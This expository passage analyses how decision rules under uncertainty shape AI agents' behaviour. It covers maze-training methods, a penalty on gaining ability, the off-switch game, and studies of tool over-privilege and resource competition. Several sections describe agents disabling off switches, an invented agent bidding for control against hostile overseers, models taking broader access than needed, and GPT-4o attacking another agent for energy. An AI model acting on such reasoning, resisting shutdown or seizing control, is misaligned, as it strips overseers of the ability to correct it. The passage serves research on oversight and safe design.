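Designers can also use decision rules to choose what an agent practises on. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues trained simulated agents to find a goal among obstacles, then tested them on mazes they had never seen. In one version, a program placed the obstacles at random, and in another, the program tried to make the agent's score as low as possible, which corresponds to maximin. The second program could succeed by walling off the goal, which would teach the agent nothing because the maze would be impossible to solve.

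The paper's own method, PAIRED, corresponds to minimax regret. It adds a second agent and rewards the program that builds the mazes with the second agent's score minus the first's. The program gets no reward for an impossible maze because both agents fail. Its reward is highest for mazes that the second agent can solve and the first cannot, so the mazes become harder as the first agent improves.

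| Training method | Solved the "Labyrinth" test | Solved the "Maze" test |
|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest score (maximin) | 10% | 0% |
| Largest regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |

An agent trained this way can reach its goal in more situations, so it has more goal-robust power. Whether that is good depends on which goal it has learned. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its designers intended. For example, a simulated mouse rewarded for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used similar training to address this problem.

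Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and is outside the corner in one maze out of 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training for the highest average reward barely penalises it. But its regret in that one maze can be as high as 1. A program that searches for high-regret mazes will therefore train the mouse on them until it learns to follow the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to the minimax-regret optimum is also close to the best possible under the intended goal, however common the unusual mazes become after training.

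The researchers tested three kinds of maze and varied the share of training mazes that could reveal the wrong goal from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent. Training on random mazes worked only when the share reached about 10 per cent in two kinds of maze and 1 per cent in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked at 1 per cent, and some worked at lower shares. The most advanced method worked in all three kinds of maze at every share tested, but only when the researchers gave it the best achievable score in each maze.

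Without that information, the training program has to estimate regret from the best score so far. This failed in the most complex environment, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. High scores were so rare in the informative mazes that the program underestimated the highest possible score there, and the method did worse than random training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the unusual mazes. If designers reward the wrong behaviour there, regret-based training will teach the wrong goal just as thoroughly. Minimax regret shapes what the agent learns, but the agent does not necessarily use the rule itself when it later faces an uncertain choice.

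### A penalty for gaining ability

Neither design tells an agent how much power is too much. Alexander Turner, whose theorems about power and final states came up earlier, proposed a direct penalty in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) and developed it in a thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Designers give the agent a set of extra goals, which can be arbitrary. Before each action, the agent estimates how much the action would change its ability to achieve each of them, compared with doing nothing:

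penalised reward = reward − λ × total change in ability ÷ scale

λ is the strength of the penalty, and the scale stops the result from depending on the units. Suppose buying computers would earn a reward of 3 and raise the agent's ability to achieve three extra goals from 10 each to 16, 14 and 12. The total change is 12. If the scale is 30, the agent's total ability when it does nothing, the penalty is 0.4λ. With λ at 5 the agent buys the computers, for a penalised reward of 1. With λ at 10 the penalised reward is −1, so it does nothing.

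The penalty also covers losses of ability, which discourages the agent from breaking things. It can also discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If an engineer is about to switch the agent off, doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch would count as a large change in its abilities.

Turner's thesis reports that the method works in both simple and complex environments. But the agent's ability to achieve many goals is closest to goal-agnostic power, which differs from control over people. The penalty would discourage building a harmless cash reserve as well as gaining a monopoly on pumps. It could also fail to discourage an action that gave the agent control over somebody without changing its ability to achieve any of the extra goals.

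### An agent unsure what people want

A different approach makes the agent uncertain about its own goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person always approves what is good for them and rejects what is bad, the robot never does worse on average by deferring. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem about free information.

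*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with Rob, an AI assistant that may book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

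Neth's first objection is that an agent might not value learning. As the urn examples showed, an agent may pay to avoid information if it lacks single probabilities or gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Even an expected-utility maximiser can have reason to refuse free information if it is not certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. No agent running on a real computer could be certain of that, because exact updating takes too much computation in complex problems.

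His second objection applies even if Rob does value learning. Suppose Rob now thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40. Alice's answer has a probability ε of being wrong, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she does not know her own mind. Then:

value of deferring = 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Rob does better by not asking once ε is above about 1.2 per cent. It would still be willing to hear Alice's answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth accepts that this can be sensible if Rob's beliefs about her are reasonable. But designers wanted a machine that defers even when they have made mistakes in specifying what it values and believes.

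Rob would act differently under more cautious rules. Under maximin, it would do nothing, which guarantees 0, because booking could lose 10 and deferring could lead Alice to approve a bad booking by mistake. Under minimax regret, its largest regret would be 10 from booking and 90ε from deferring, since Alice might wrongly reject a hotel worth 90 to her. It would defer as long as ε, her error rate, was below about 11 per cent, a much higher rate than the expected-utility Rob accepts. But if it could set no limit on her error rate, it would book without asking.

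In other versions of the game, the robot also defers only under certain conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when people are not fully rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which the robot defers less when the person is better informed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a further risk that a robot with another way to learn what people want might disable its switch first, learn what they want, and only then decide.

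### When deferring is the worst case

A maximin Rob is harmless because doing nothing is safe for it. Doing nothing may not be safe for an agent whose overseers might interfere with its goal. In this invented example, such an agent can defer to its overseers or make a bid for control, but it does not know whether they are benign or hostile, or whether a bid would succeed.

| | Benign, bid would succeed | Benign, bid would fail | Hostile, bid would succeed | Hostile, bid would fail |
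|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | 10 | 10 | d | d |
| Bid for control | 8 | −20 | 8 | −20 |

The choice depends on d, the agent's payoff from deferring to hostile overseers.

| | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Defer, if d = 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Bid, if d = 0 | −20 | 30 |
| Defer, if d = −50 | −50 | 58 |
| Bid, if d = −50 | −20 | 30 |

Under both maximin and minimax regret, the agent defers if d is 0 and bids for control if d is −50. It switches to the bid when d falls below −20 under maximin, and below −22 under minimax regret.

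Neither rule takes account of how likely hostile overseers are. Suppose d is −50, the chance of hostility is 1 per cent, and a bid has an even chance of success. The expected payoff is then 9.4 for deferring and −6 for bidding, so an agent that maximises expected value defers. It would bid only if it thought the chance of hostility was above about 27 per cent. Here the cautious rules are more dangerous than maximising expected value, because even a remote possibility of hostility is enough to make the agent bid.

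Whether the agent defers therefore depends on what it counts as its worst case. Designers could change this by making failed bids worse for the agent. If a failed bid scores −100 instead of −20, agents using either rule defer again, even with d at −50. Designers could also make deferring less bad for the agent, for example by promising to store it instead of deleting it, provided the agent believes them. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids the problem in another way, because it associates the worst case with unprecedented actions. When all its own plans look worthless, it defers to the mentor without first checking that the mentor will do better.

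### What language models choose when the odds are unknown

Developers do not normally program language models to follow maximin or minimax regret, so researchers have to infer from the models' choices how they handle uncertainty. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered bets to Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers. When the odds were known, it switched sharply from a sure payment to a gamble as soon as the gamble had the higher expected value. Given a choice between a 50 per cent chance of winning and an unknown chance, it strongly preferred the known odds.

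The model behaved much like an expected-value maximiser when the odds were known, but more like Ellsberg's subjects when they were unknown. A prompt asking for mild fear was enough to make it refuse every gamble. Choosing between two bets does not show whether a model would gather resources to protect itself against uncertainty.

Studies of how AI agents choose software tools come closer to that question. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that could complete it. Three tools had narrow access, such as permission to update one employee's record through the normal system, and three had broader access or bypassed safeguards. The first call to each narrow tool failed with a temporary error. The researchers counted how often a model used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

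Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30 per cent of tasks. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, but below 10 per cent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 began with a broad tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after one narrow tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

Yang and colleagues suggest that failures make agents less confident in the narrow tools. If so, these agents responded to doubt by taking more access than they needed. But a failure is also evidence that a narrow tool is unreliable, so trying something else may be reasonable. The experiment cannot distinguish a reasonable response to failure from a general preference for access under uncertainty.

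Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models and added a label showing how much access each tool had. The label reduced premature use of broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while an irrelevant label about response times did not help. On most models, the access label mainly delayed the switch to a broad tool until the model had tried all the narrow ones. Adding an instruction to use the least access necessary worked better, in the best case raising the share of tasks completed without any broad tool from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent.

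Some of the overreach therefore seems to come from models giving too little weight to how much access they use, rather than from seeking access. Two other studies fit this reading. *FORTIS* (2026) found that models often treated a request covering several items as needing a tool with access to everything, even though they could have used a narrow tool repeatedly. In *OverAct* (2026), most of the unnecessary tool calls looked up extra information closely related to the request.

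### Scarcity is not uncertainty

Other experiments give agents a reason to compete for resources. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed pairs of agents in a simulated world where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt described the situation as a game. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. The percentages and reported spreads are consistent with only six trials per condition, so the rates are imprecise.

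*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) compared scarce, moderate and abundant resources. Some models almost never harmed people to get resources, while others did so up to 36 times in one simulation, even when resources were abundant. *The Energy Society* (2026) cut the number of jobs agents could do to earn energy from 12 to 6 per round. The larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, while three small ones remained active throughout.

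These studies varied how much there was to share, not how much the agents knew about the future. Scarcity and uncertainty are separate conditions, since an agent can know that food is scarce or be unsure whether it will be plentiful.

Training can also change how often a model's answers contain power-seeking reasoning. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested successive versions of OLMo-3-7B on 76 prompts on topics such as avoiding shutdown and copying itself. The share of answers containing such reasoning was 25.0 per cent before the final stages of training. It rose to 46.1 per cent early in a stage that rewarded answers a program could check, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. Two AI judges agreed on only about 69 per cent of the answers on average, so the direction of change is more reliable than the exact figures. The prompts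 did not vary how uncertain the model was.

None of these experiments varies the information an agent has about the odds, holds its goal and payoffs fixed, and measures how much it acquires. A study could do this with a stock-ordering problem like the one in *AIM-Bench* (2025), where language models decide how much to buy before demand is revealed. Suppose each unit costs 4 and sells for 10, unsold units are worthless, and demand will be either 50 or 150. The study would tell one group of models that the two levels are equally likely, and tell another only that both are possible.

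| What the model does | Order |
|---|---|
| Maximises expected profit, with equal odds | 150 |
| Minimises its largest regret, with unknown odds | 110 |
| Maximises its worst profit, with unknown odds | 50 |

In this case a cautious model would buy less when it did not know the odds. If it had to pay 10 for each unit it failed to supply, the maximin order would rise from 50 to 100. Researchers would therefore have to vary this penalty, or they might mistake a response to it for a general attitude to uncertainty. An order above 150 would be hoarding under any of these rules, because nobody would buy the extra units.

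The study would also need many trials, several wordings and a range of goals, since calling the situation a game changed GPT-4o's behaviour so much. The models would have to draw on a supply that other agents need, so that researchers could test whether uncertainty leads to power over others. An overseer should also be able to reduce the models' orders, to test whether models that know less about the odds are less willing to accept the cut.
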